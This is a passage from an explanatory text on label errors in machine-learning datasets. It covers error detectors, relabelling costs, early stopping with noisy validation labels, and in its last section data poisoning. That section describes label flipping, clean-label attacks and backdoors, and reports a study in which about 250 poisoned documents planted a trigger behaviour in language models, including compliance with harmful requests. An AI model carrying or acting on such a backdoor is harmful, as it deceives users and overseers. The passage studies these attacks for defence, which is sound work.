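The averaged margin did best of the three throughout, and none of the other versions of confident learning beat it on these datasets. Confident learning determines how many items to flag, which might make the comparison seem unfair to it, so Pickler and colleagues ran a second comparison in which the averaged margin flagged the same number of items as confident learning. On Food-101N, confident learning with pruning by noise rate then missed 52% of the errors, while the averaged margin missed 27%.

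On a set of fetal heart recordings with 20% symmetric noise, Pickler and colleagues' score missed 31% of the errors, while the best detector missed 21%. They call the score nearly optimal in all 17 settings, which is too generous given this result. The score is still a sensible default when a dataset's owners don't know what kind of errors it contains.

The results also cast doubt on the need for held-out predictions. One detector, which averages a similar margin, missed 8% of pair-flip errors on CIFAR-10 when the model trained on every item and 19% when the detector used only held-out predictions. Holding items out leaves less data to train on, and the separate models may differ in confidence, which makes their predictions hard to rank together. Holding items out did help some detectors that use a single epoch when the model had memorised many wrong labels. Averaging over epochs helped more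 and needed only one training run.

Human errors were much harder to find than artificial ones. The benchmark used the same pictures and the same type of network for both, but the averaged margin missed 7% of the symmetric errors in CIFAR-10 and 23% of the human errors in the aggregate set of CIFAR-10N. The noise rate probably explains at most a small part of this difference. Fewer errors also mean fewer flags, but lowering symmetric noise from 50% to 20% only raised the share of missed errors from 5.7% to 7.2%. People confuse animals that look alike, and those errors are harder to spot than a random one such as a frog labelled "truck".

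The aggregate set is also harder than the worst one, although its noise rate is much lower. A vote of three workers removes the mistakes that only one of them made and leaves those that at least two made, which a model is also more likely to make. In addition, some of the "errors" may be correct labels. For roughly 240 images, about 5% of the errors in the aggregate set, all three workers agreed on a label other than the official one. If the workers were right, a detector would score lower for not flagging these images.

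### A cleaning job

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 items and 9,000 wrong labels, and the averaged margin works as well as it did on the aggregate set. If the owners flag 9,000 items, about 6,900 of them will have wrong labels and 2,100 will have correct ones. The other 2,100 wrong labels will go unflagged. If experts correct every flagged error, the noise rate will fall from 9% to about 2.1%.

At $100 an hour and two minutes per item, checking the flagged items costs $30,000, or about $4.35 per error found. Checking the whole dataset would cost $333,000. Only one in 43 of the other 91,000 items has a wrong label, so checking them at random would cost about $144 per error found.

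Like the benchmark, this calculation assumes that the owners know the noise rate and that relabelling is perfect. If they don't know the rate, they can estimate it from a random audit, or they can check the ranked list in batches and stop when too few labels in a batch turn out to be wrong. An expert who is wrong 3% of the time would leave about 270 errors among the flagged items, for a total of about 2,400. Ordinary workers who are wrong 18% of the time would leave about 1,600, for a total of 3,700. They would probably do worse, because the flagged items are harder than average.

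Owners who can't afford any relabelling could delete the flagged items, which would leave 91,000 items with a noise rate of 2.3%, or replace each flagged label with the class the model predicts. If the model predicts another class for all 9,000 items, replacing the labels turns 2,100 correct ones into wrong ones and leaves the dataset with at least 4,200 errors.

Pickler and colleagues found that using a few trusted labels to tune the detector, for example to choose which epochs to average, was rarely worth the work. On the aggregate set, checking 5% of the labels and tuning with them reduced the share of missed errors from 23.3% to 22.3%. Checking flagged items instead would correct far more errors for the same effort.

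Cleaning a test set this way can make the model look more accurate than it is, because the review misses items where the model and the label give the same wrong answer. Suppose 80 of 1,000 test labels are wrong, and the model is wrong about 50 items, including 20 where its answer matches a wrong label. The model disagrees with 90 labels, of which 60 are wrong and 30 are right. If experts review those 90 and correct the 60, the model will appear to be 97% accurate, although its true accuracy is 95%. The 20 items with shared mistakes will still be scored as correct for this model and as errors for any other model that gets them right. It is safer to flag test items with several different models, and to check a random sample of the items that none of them flagged.

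### Errors that the model learns

A detector of this kind finds labels that conflict with the pattern in the rest of the data. If the wrong labels form a pattern, the model learns it, and those labels no longer conflict with what the model predicts. Suppose the volunteer labels every fox cub "cat". A model trained on these labels will confidently predict "cat" for cubs, and all the cubs will get low scores.

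Held-out predictions don't help find the mistake when all the cubs in a dataset have the same wrong label. Holding out one cub prevents the model from memorising that cub's label, but the model still learns the mistake from the others. For the same reason, the dataset's owners should keep a burst of ten nearly identical photographs in the same part when they split the data. Otherwise the model will predict the label of one photograph after training on near-copies with the same mistake.

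In the Clothing1M class where most of the checked labels are wrong, Pickler and colleagues found that most detectors did no better than random choice. In such a class, a correct label may look more out of place than a wrong one. In *Step-E*, Du (2025) acknowledges the same limitation for methods that discard high-loss items. Attackers who know which detector the owners use could exploit this limitation.

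### Rare items with correct labels

A trained model can also lead us to flag a correct label because the item is unusual. If the garden camera took only three photographs of a fox with mange, the model may predict "dog" for all of them, making the correct label "fox" look wrong each time. Fang and colleagues point out that correctly labelled but ambiguous items can have scores as high as those of mislabelled ones.

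The problem is worst when looking for rare events, such as fraudulent payments or failing machines. *Agree to Disagree* (Hofmann, VanNostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared two datasets after ten epochs of training. The losses for right and wrong labels were clearly separate in a set of handwritten digits with 20% random errors, but they overlapped in Annthyroid, a standard anomaly-detection dataset.

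Hofmann and colleagues give two reasons for the overlap. Networks learn common classes faster than rare ones, so even a correctly labelled anomaly has a high loss for much of training. Anomalies also have little in common with each other. One fraudulent payment may not resemble the next, so the model can't learn what a typical one looks like.

A single noise rate is misleading for such data too. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent. An automatic rule labels 200 payments "fraud", but only 100 of them are, and it labels the other 100 frauds "normal". The overall noise rate is 2%, but half of the "fraud" labels are wrong, compared with about 1% of the "normal" labels. If the owners flag the most doubtful 2% of each group, they will check only four "fraud" labels and miss at least 96 of the wrong ones. If they instead flag the 200 payments with the highest losses in the whole dataset,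 the list may include all 100 correctly labelled frauds, and deleting the flagged payments would then leave the model no correct examples of fraud.

Hofmann and colleagues designed a method called Unity for this situation. It trains two networks with different starting values and first accepts labels where both networks agree and the loss has been low. Where the networks disagree, it accepts some labels that one predicts confidently and the other doesn't. This keeps some unusual items that a filter based on loss alone would discard. For the remaining items, Unity trains another network to give normal items similar representations and anomalies distant ones, without requiring the anomalies to resemble each other. It then uses these representations to correct labels.

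On ten datasets, this reduced the noise rate to between a half and a seventh of its original level, while keeping 68–73% of the items for training. In the best case, Unity's F1 score for finding anomalies was 0.83, compared with 0.52 for a competing method. The initial labels all came from automatic detectors, so it is unclear how well Unity would handle human mistakes.

Discarding many correct labels can be worthwhile if only accuracy on common items matters. Du's method, Step-E, leaves out the items with the highest loss at each epoch, and more of them as training continues. On CIFAR-100N, where 40% of the labels are wrong, it was leaving out about 45% of the images by the end. These included about 77% of the wrongly labelled images, so roughly 7,000 of the 22,500 discarded images had correct labels. Accuracy still rose from 43.3% to 50.4%, while training on the official labels gave 60.5%.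 Du used the official labels to decide how many images to leave out, which would be impossible with an unchecked dataset. Du also warns that the method could remove rare patterns or minority groups, and average accuracy wouldn't show this.

Owners can reduce false alarms by ranking items separately within each class and by having someone check the flagged items before deleting any. The class thresholds in confident learning are also meant to reduce false alarms, but an unusual kind of fox can still be wrongly flagged because all foxes share the same threshold.

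### Detectors built on pretrained models

The detectors in the benchmark learn only from the suspect dataset, but a pretrained model can provide separate evidence. The simplest approach is to compare each item's label with those of its nearest neighbours, the items that the model represents most similarly. If a photograph is labelled "cat" but nine of its ten nearest neighbours are not, its label is doubtful. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, SimiFeat, which doesn't require training a classifier on the dataset.

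Neighbours can share a systematic error, though. The nearest neighbours of a fox cub are other cubs, and if the volunteer labelled them all "cat", their labels will all agree. A better check for this kind of error predicts the label without using the observed ones. Some models learn from captioned pictures and can estimate how well a picture matches the word "cat" without using the volunteer's labels. For text, Goswami and colleagues mention a method that looks for items on which a pretrained language model has a high loss.

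These models have blind spots too. A model trained on few images of fox cubs may also label them cats. If a language model wrote the labels, checking them with the same model, or one trained on similar data, will probably confirm many of its mistakes. The benchmark by Pickler and colleagues leaves out all such detectors because they rely on outside data, so it doesn't show whether they would find more of the human errors.

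Fang and colleagues combine three kinds of evidence: how many of an item's neighbours have a different label, how far the item lies from the nearest cluster, and how badly the model predicted its label during training. A statistical procedure then divides the items into two groups, so the dataset's owners don't have to know the noise rate. With 40% symmetric noise on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the method found at least 98% of the wrong labels. Readers also need the false-alarm rate to judge this result, because a detector that flagged every item would find all the wrong labels. They tested only symmetric noise, which is the easiest kind to detect.

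### Relabelling flagged items or buying new ones

Money spent on checking flagged items could have paid for labels on new ones. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, compared the two with a budget of 12,000 labels from ordinary annotators. They used four language tasks whose datasets already had several labels per item, so they could simulate each way of spending the budget. In the targeted version, they labelled 10,000 items once and trained a model on them. They then bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 items with the highest loss, and took a vote. These are the scores, averaged over the models they trained:

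| Use of the 12,000 labels | Offensive language | Logical relation between sentences | Sentiment | Finding answers in news articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 items, three labels each | 80.4 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| 12,000 items, one label each | 81.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 28.6 |
| 10,000 items, 1,000 of them relabelled | 81.6 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 29.2 |

Of the three choices, labelling everything three times did worst on every task and targeted relabelling did best, but by less than one point. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.5 points on the first two tasks, 1.5 on sentiment and 4.5 on the last, so any one of these gains could be due to chance, although all four are in the same direction. On the first two tasks, a method that learned a transition matrix from 12,000 single labels did slightly better than relabelling.

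The choice of items to relabel mattered. When Chen and colleagues relabelled 1,000 items at random, one of the models did worse on all four tasks than it had with 12,000 single labels. On the sentiment task, 57% of the labels they flagged by loss were wrong, compared with 60% for a margin score, 47% for distance from the centre of the class, and only 19% for a score based on the average probability of the observed label. Pickler and colleagues later got good results with a score that ranks items in the same way as this last one, so the 19% figure may be due to a fault in the experiment.

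A rough calculation shows why the choice of items to relabel matters. Suppose annotators are wrong 20% of the time on a yes-or-no task, their errors are random and independent, and there is enough money for 12,000 labels. By Angluin and Laird's factor of $(1-2\eta)^2$, labelling 12,000 items once each is worth about 4,320 nearly noise-free labels. The alternative is to label 10,000 items, of which 2,000 will get wrong labels, and use the other 2,000 labels to get two more votes on each of 1,000 flagged items. If 570 of the flagged labels are wrong, a majority vote will correct 64% of them and make 4% of the other 430 wrong, which leaves about 1,650 errors in the dataset. It is then worth about 4,480 nearly noise-free labels, compared with 3,830 if the 1,000 items are chosen at random. Relabelling is better than labelling new items here when at least 48% of the flagged labels are wrong.

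These figures are close enough together to explain the small gains Chen and colleagues found. They also suggest that a larger share of the budget could go to relabelling if the detector stayed as accurate further down its list. Chen and colleagues tried several splits on the sentiment task, and the best was to label 8,000 items and relabel 2,000 of them.

The calculation assumes that new items are free, and any cost of obtaining them would strengthen the case for relabelling. It also assumes that a second annotator is no more likely to be wrong about a flagged item than about any other, which is optimistic. When annotators make the same mistake, the money would be better spent on one label from someone who knows the answer.

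## Stopping training before the wrong labels are memorised

Unlike relabelling and deletion, early stopping leaves the dataset unchanged, including its wrong labels. It relies on the fact that networks usually learn patterns that many items share before they memorise the labels of particular items. For part of its training, a network can therefore be much more accurate than the labels it is trained on, and early stopping aims to keep a version of the network from that period.

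### Shared patterns first, single labels later

In the 2017 paper *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on randomly assigned labels, and the networks still fitted their training sets. Random labels contain no pattern, so the networks must have memorised them. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, published the same year, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues found that networks learn simple patterns before they start to memorise.

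The earlier example of 100 similar fox photographs, 90 labelled "fox" and ten "cat", shows why. Suppose "fox" counts as +1 and "cat" as −1, and the model's score for each photograph is the sum of two numbers, one shared by all 100 photographs and one specific to that photograph. Each training step moves every number in the direction that reduces the error. All 100 photographs affect the shared number, but only one affects each individual number, so the shared number moves about 100 times as fast. If a step removes 20% of the remaining error in the shared number, it removes about 0.2% in the individual ones.

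The shared number heads for the average label, which is 0.8. A photograph labelled "cat" then needs an individual number of −1.8 to bring its score down to −1. After $t$ steps, its score is roughly

$$0.8\,(1-0.8^t) - 1.8\,(1-0.998^t).$$

After 20 steps the score is 0.72, so the model classifies the animal as a fox despite its label. The score falls below zero only after about 290 steps, when the model has memorised the wrong label. Stopping at any point between 20 and 290 steps gives the right answer for all 100 photographs.

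Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2020) proved a result of this kind in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping Is Provably Robust to Label Noise for Overparameterized Neural Networks*. They assumed that the items form clusters and that most labels in each cluster are right. Under these assumptions, the first steps of training fit the most common label in each cluster, and the network's weights have to move much further from their starting values to fit the exceptions. The proof covers networks with a single hidden layer, so it applies to larger networks only by analogy.

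In this calculation, the speed of learning depends on how many items share a pattern, not on whether their labels are true. A model will learn a mistake shared by 50 photographs faster than a correct label that applies to only one.

### The two phases in an experiment

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, followed both phases epoch by epoch. They corrupted some of the labels in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, using symmetric noise, then trained a small network on it for 200 epochs. The figures below are averages over ten runs, measured on correctly labelled test images.

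| Noise rate | Best accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch by which half the wrong labels were memorised | Accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | – | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 18 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 20 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 21 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 23 | 20.0% |

At 40% noise, after five epochs, the network predicted the true digit for 95.7% of the mislabelled training images. By the end of training, it reproduced 98% of the wrong labels. Its final accuracy on new images was slightly above the share of training labels that were correct, about what it would be if the network gave each new image the label of a similar training image.

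The training score does not show this decline, because it rose throughout. At 40% noise, the network agreed with 59.1% of its training labels at epoch 5 and 98.7% at epoch 200. With correct labels, stopping early would have gained at most 0.1 points, the gap between the final version and the best one.

Baygorrea and Gomes limit their conclusions to one small architecture, two sets of simple images and synthetic noise. Within those limits, the pattern persisted when they repeated the symmetric-noise runs with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and with several changes to the training procedure. Averaged over noise rates from 20% to 80%, the last epoch scored 36 to 40 points below the best one in every variant.

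### Choosing the moment

In practice, the network's owners don't know its true test accuracy, so they need another measure to decide when to stop. The most direct one is accuracy on a validation set with trusted labels. The alternative is to hold out part of the noisy dataset and use its labels as they are, which Toner and Storkey call noisy early stopping. After each epoch, their procedure measures accuracy on the held-out labels. If the score is the highest so far, it saves the network and resets a counter. Otherwise it adds one to the counter. When the counter reaches a preset limit, known as the patience, training ends and the procedure restores the saved network. With a patience of three and scores of 52%, 57%, 58%, 56%, 57% and 55%, training would end after the sixth epoch and the owners would keep the network from the third.

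Other rules need no held-out data. Label Wave, which Yuan, Feng and Liu proposed in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2024), counts the training items whose predicted class has changed since the last check. Fewer predictions change as the network learns the shared patterns, then more change as it memorises individual labels. Label Wave keeps the version of the network from the low point between these phases. If 12%, 6%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 9% of predictions change in successive epochs, it keeps the version from the third epoch. Averaging the counts over the last few checks can smooth out fluctuations.

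Baygorrea and Gomes compared several rules on the same runs. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, compared with the best epoch.

| Stopping rule | 0% noise | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (epoch 200) | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Training loss levels off | 0.8 | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Peak of statistical complexity | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
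| Noisy validation, 5,000 images | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Noisy validation, 500 images | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Label Wave, no smoothing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Label Wave, smoothed over three epochs | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

Waiting for the training loss to level off is nearly useless, because by then the network has memorised most of the wrong labels. Statistical complexity, which Baygorrea and Gomes studied, is low when predictions are either undecided or certain and high in between. Its peak was a good signal for when to stop at 20% and 40% noise. At higher rates the peak moved later while the best epoch moved earlier, and stopping at the peak lost up to 60 points, a failure that tests on mildly corrupted data would not have revealed.

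The table has no row for a clean validation set, but a very large one would pick the best epoch and lose nothing. Noisy validation and Label Wave came close to that at every noise rate up to 60%. Label Wave's result needs some caution because Baygorrea and Gomes wrote their own version from the published description and used true labels to pick the unsmoothed setting from 16 candidate rules. But they then tested that setting on different runs and different images, where it lost an average of 0.5 points, compared with 0.8 for noisy validation with 1,000 images.

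The size of the noisy validation set mattered only at 80% noise. When two versions of the network disagree about an image and the first is right, a correct validation label always matches the first version's prediction. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, the label matches the first prediction 60% of the time, the second 4.4% of the time and neither otherwise. Telling two similar versions apart then takes about twice as many labels as it would if every label were correct. At 80% noise, the label matches the first prediction 20% of the time and the second 8.9% of the time, and the comparison takes about 23 times as many labels as it would with correct ones.

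### Why noisy validation often works

Under Toner and Storkey's ranking theorem, noisy validation is guaranteed to pick the best version only when the noise is symmetric. They also prove weaker guarantees, including one that the ranking is still right when label errors are more common on some items than others, provided that the errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes and are unrelated to the models' own mistakes. Networks trained on the same noise are unlikely to make mistakes unrelated to it, so they expected noisy validation to do much worse than clean validation in most of their experiments.

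Early stopping worked about as well with noisy validation labels as with clean ones in experiments on ten noisy image datasets. The experiments used six loss functions and a patience of ten epochs. Noisy validation matched or beat clean validation in 93% of the 60 combinations of dataset and loss function. This criterion is lenient, because any overlap between the two ranges of results counts as a match, and each range comes from only three runs. In one case noisy validation averaged 53.9% accuracy and clean validation 75.1%, which still counted as a match because the noisy runs varied by 28 points either way. Most of the matches were much closer.

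The following calculation suggests why the theory is too pessimistic about networks. Suppose the noise is pair-flip at a rate of 40%. A network that gets every item right agrees with 60% of the validation labels. Now suppose that a network that has memorised its training labels gets 60% of new items right and gives the flipped label for the other 40%. If its mistakes are independent of those in the validation labels, it agrees with 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of them. The score on the noisy validation set falls by only eight points while the true accuracy falls by 40, but the smaller drop is enough to show when memorisation has set in.

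Toner and Storkey also trained a neural network on the dataset where using noisy labels to choose a decision tree's depth had worked so badly. The network's accuracy on noisy labels and its accuracy on true labels peaked at nearly the same point in training. They regard their theory as incomplete and don't claim to know why the network behaved so differently from the trees.

Validation on noisy labels still relies on the majority assumption. On MNIST with asymmetric noise, noisy and clean validation gave almost the same results until the noise rate reached 33%, where the true class was no longer the most common label. Above that rate, the results diverged immediately. With symmetric noise on Fashion-MNIST, the same happened at 90%.

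Ma and colleagues made a similar check in their medical benchmark. For each run they recorded the test accuracy at its best epoch, at the epoch with the highest noisy validation score, and on average over the last five epochs. These are the results for ordinary training:

| Images and labels | Best epoch | Chosen by noisy validation | Last five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue, 50% symmetric noise | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
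| Colorectal tissue, 50% instance-dependent noise | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| Skin lesions, 50% instance-dependent noise | 69.6% | 66.5% | 55.4% |
| Retinal photographs (DRTiD), real errors | 61.5% | 59.4% | 46.4% |
| Retinal photographs (Kaggle DR+), real errors | 70.7% | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), real errors | 43.1% | 34.3% | 37.1% |

Noisy validation recovered most of the available accuracy in the first four rows. On CheXpert it did worse than no stopping at all, although the three-point difference could be chance, given only three runs. One likely cause is that the validation and test labels follow different rules. Software extracted CheXpert's training labels from radiologists' reports, and Ma and colleagues counted uncertain findings as negative. Eight radiologists labelled the test set, in which findings judged uncertain but likely count as positive. A network that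 learned to treat uncertain findings as negative would score highly in validation and badly in the test.

### Errors that are learned early

The second row of that table also shows a limit that the stopping rule can't remove. Noisy validation picked almost exactly the right epoch, but accuracy there was still about 17 points lower than under symmetric noise. By its best epoch, the network had already learned many of the errors. A small drop in accuracy from the best epoch therefore shows only that training stopped at about the right time.

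Pair-flip errors are the simplest kind of mistake with a pattern. In Baygorrea and Gomes's runs with 40% pair-flip noise, the network after one epoch gave the flipped class to 21% of the mislabelled images and to about 19% of all images, so it had learned the flip as a rule rather than memorising individual labels. These early errors did little lasting harm. Noisy validation with 1,000 images lost an average of 0.7 points on MNIST over noise rates of 10% to 40%, and 2.0 on Fashion-MNIST at rates of 20% and 40%. Correct labels were still the majority in every class, so further training on the shared patterns favoured them.

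Label errors that depend on an item's content are more dangerous. Suppose a keyword rule labels every review containing the word "great" as positive, including those that say "not great". If 1,000 of the validation reviews contain the word and 100 of these are negative, a model that follows this rule will match all 1,000 labels, while one that handles negation correctly will match only 900. The worse model therefore gets the higher score on the noisy labels, and that score will keep rising as the network learns the rule.

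Zhu's doctoral thesis compares the effects of two kinds of label error on fine-tuning RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. When the errors were unrelated to the text, the model's accuracy rose at first, and it memorised the errors only later. In that case, using a noisy validation set to decide when to stop worked about as well as much more elaborate methods. When the errors came from keyword rules and similar sources, the model often fitted the wrong labels faster than the right ones, and a noisy validation set no longer reliably showed when to stop. Early stopping could still help, but it needed at least a small validation set with clean labels.

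At some noise rates there is no good time to stop training. Baygorrea and Gomes also replaced every MNIST label with a wrong one. Test accuracy was below the 10% expected from guessing throughout training, and it finished at 0.5%, because the network had learned which digit each image was *not*. A network may also learn a planted trigger early, because many poisoned images share it, so early stopping is not a dependable defence against backdoors.

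### Rare items and late improvement

Early stopping also prevents the network from memorising correct labels. Feldman (2019) explains why this matters in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* Many datasets contain a long tail of rare kinds of item, each with only one or a few examples. The network can label similar items correctly in future only by memorising those examples, because the dataset contains no other information about how to label them. But the network cannot distinguish a rare item from a mislabelled one.

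Suppose 5% of the animals that will pass the garden camera belong to kinds with a single training photograph each, such as a black fox that looks like a cat. Assume that a network that has memorised the photograph's label will apply it to other animals of that kind, and that a network that hasn't will always be wrong about them. If 2% of the labels are wrong, memorising these photographs adds 4.9 percentage points to overall accuracy. Memorising the wrong labels of common animals lowers accuracy, but probably only slightly. Twenty per cent noise lowered the accuracy of Baygorrea and Gomes's network by 12 points, which in proportion is about one point at 2% noise, so training to the end would be better. With 20% noise, memorising the rare photographs would add four points, but memorising the wrong labels of common animals would subtract about 12, so it would be better to stop early.

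Ma and colleagues found direct evidence that networks learn correct labels late in small classes. On skin lesions with 20% instance-dependent noise, the correctly labelled images of two small classes had higher losses early in training than most of the mislabelled images. The defence they were studying, Co-teaching, trains two networks on the items with low losses, so it discarded every correctly labelled image in those two classes and ended with zero accuracy on both. Early stopping discards nothing, but a network stopped that early in training would not have learned those images either.

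Overall validation accuracy barely changes when a network fails on a rare class. If a class makes up 1% of the data, getting all of it wrong lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. When rare classes matter, it is better to check the accuracy of each class separately, which requires enough validation items in the small ones.

Accuracy can also recover after starting to fall. This is a form of double descent, in which the test error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. Toner and Storkey cite earlier work in which the second peak in accuracy was higher than the first when only about 5% of labels were wrong. A procedure that stops after ten epochs without improvement would never reach that second peak.

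Short patience seems to have caused trouble in their own experiments too. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, stopping early gave worse results than full training for all six loss functions. With one of them, accuracy was 84.6% when training stopped based on noisy validation labels and 89.6% when it ran to the end. Clean validation labels with the same patience gave only 85.4%, so wrong validation labels can't have been the main problem. The clean procedure could have chosen the better network if it had continued to the last epoch. Noisy early stopping still beat full training in about three quarters of all 60 combinations.

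A safer procedure is to train for the full planned time, save the network at regular intervals and choose among the saved versions afterwards. This avoids having to set a patience, but uses the computing time that stopping early would have saved.

### When a model sees each item only once

Developers often train large language models on so much text that the models see most of it only once, so early stopping helps much less. In the experiments above, the network memorised wrong labels by seeing them repeatedly over many epochs. At 40% noise, Baygorrea and Gomes's network reproduced only 0.8% of the wrong labels after one pass through the data, compared with 0.6% expected by chance. Stopping partway through a single pass would mostly prevent the network from learning from the remaining data.

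A language model has far more capacity than that small network, so the figure may not apply to it. Its training text is also less varied than the number of documents suggests. If a thousand websites copy the same false statement, the model trains on it a thousand times in a single pass. The statement is then a shared pattern, which the model may learn as readily as a true one, and no stopping time would separate the two. Removing duplicates before training addresses this more directly.

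When a model trains in a single pass over the data, developers also have less need for a separate validation set to detect memorisation. They can measure the loss on each new batch just before training on it, which tests the model on text it hasn't seen, apart from any duplicates. But the new text may repeat mistakes from earlier batches, and this test, like any noisy validation set, won't reveal that the model has learned them.

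In fine-tuning, by contrast, developers often repeat a small dataset several times. Stopping early is then useful if the errors are random, as Zhu's results with RoBERTa suggest. Zhu also found that a small amount of noise in the fine-tuning data could seriously mislead a large language model that was learning to translate. The model already had much of the ability it needed, and fine-tuning mainly taught it what kind of answer to give. If a few examples are enough to teach that, a few bad ones may do damage before there is any sensible point to stop.

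### What early stopping costs

Early stopping saves computing time. A network that peaks at epoch 5, with a patience of ten, trains for 15 epochs instead of 200, with a quick check after each one. The main drawback is that the held-out data can't be used for training. Setting aside 1,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images would hardly matter, but DRTiD has only 2,000 images for training and validation together, and Ma and colleagues used 400 of them for validation. Baygorrea and Gomes's comparison doesn't reflect this loss of training data, because they took their validation images from the test set and trained on all 60,000 training images.

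After choosing a stopping time, the owners can use the held-out items for training too, by training a new network on the whole dataset for the same length of time. This roughly doubles the amount of training, and the best stopping time may be different on the whole dataset. It is better to match the number of steps than the number of epochs, because an epoch on a larger dataset contains more steps.

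A clean validation set needs fewer items than a noisy one, but each item costs more. At about $7 per trusted label, 200 items would cost $1,400, and fine-tuning on them might raise accuracy more than using them to pick an epoch. Clean validation labels are most useful when the errors probably follow a pattern, because using a larger noisy set would then only lead to choosing the wrong version of the model more consistently.

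Early stopping also has settings to choose. Label Wave doesn't need labelled validation data once someone has chosen how much to smooth its counts, but that choice can matter. At 80% noise, averaging the counts over five epochs instead of using each epoch's count increased the loss in accuracy from 1.1 points to 5.6, because smoothing delayed the stop while accuracy was falling quickly. Patience made no difference to Label Wave at noise rates between 20% and 80%, but with clean labels, a longer patience moved the typical stopping point from epoch 12 to epoch 37.

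Early stopping can only find the highest accuracy that a training method reaches, which depends partly on the learning rate and the loss function. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, Toner and Storkey's networks reached 59.5% accuracy with the usual loss and 72.7% with one designed to resist noise, although both used noisy validation data to decide when to stop. Owners will therefore want to compare several training methods on the same validation set. Trying 20 combinations of settings for 100 epochs each gives them 2,000 versions to choose from, and some of the top scorer's lead will be due to luck. They should measure the chosen version's accuracy on other items, preferably ones with trusted labels.

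## When the data were corrupted on purpose

Trusted samples, statistical checks and early stopping work best when errors fall at random. An attacker can choose errors that a trusted sample is unlikely to include, that resemble the rest of the data, or that a network learns first. How well these defences work depends on what the attacker can change and is trying to achieve.

### Types of poisoning

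In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels but not the items. A dishonest volunteer could label randomly chosen foxes as cats to make the model worse in general, or mislabel only the foxes near the henhouse to make it overlook those animals. An expert who checks one of these labels will usually notice that it is false.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters the items but every label looks correct. For example, the attacker might change a photograph labelled "fox" in a way that affects what the model learns from it, while the picture still shows a fox. An expert who relabels the photograph will agree with the existing label, so a dataset can have a noise rate of zero and still be poisoned.

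Someone who plants a backdoor wants the model to behave normally until an input contains a chosen trigger. If the volunteer labels every animal beside a red flowerpot "cat", the model may still recognise foxes as well as before, except when there is a red flowerpot beside them. Those labels are false, but a backdoor can also be planted with correct labels, which is called a clean-label attack. *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, by Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), includes two clean-label attacks among the ten it tests on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, both succeeded on more than 99% of test images that contained the trigger.

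| Attack | What the attacker changes | Usual aim | Can experts find it by relabelling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Labels | Lower accuracy, overall or on chosen items | Yes, if they check the right items |
| Backdoor with false labels | Items and labels | Hidden behaviour | Yes, though it may look like an honest mistake |
| Clean-label attack | Items | Errors on chosen inputs, or hidden behaviour | No |

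The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes label flipping, which lowers overall performance, from backdoors, which preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict the next word of a text, so the text itself supplies the labels. Much of that text comes from the public web, where an attacker can also publish.

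### How many documents an attacker needs

Earlier studies of pretraining usually measured an attack by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled. That measure makes large models look safer, because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is a lot of text to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the share was the right measure. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training). Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and the others on half or twice that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

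The planted behaviour was harmless: the model was supposed to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise above 50 as a success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text, but this made almost no difference to the attack's success.

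The same pattern appeared when the researchers resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German in response to the trigger. It also appeared in fine-tuning, where they taught models to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

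One likely reason is that the clean text doesn't contradict the poisoned text. Correctly labelled foxes offset a fox labelled "cat", but ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them provides almost no evidence against the backdoor. The result is consistent with Kearns and Li's bound, which ties the attacker's share of the data to errors on ordinary inputs.

The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, so the experiments can't show whether 250 documents would be enough for a much larger one. The planted behaviours, writing gibberish and switching languages, were also simple. A more complicated one, such as a harmful series of actions by an AI agent, might take more documents to plant.

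It is also unclear how often such a backdoor would survive the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test that process realistically. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, by an amount that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data.

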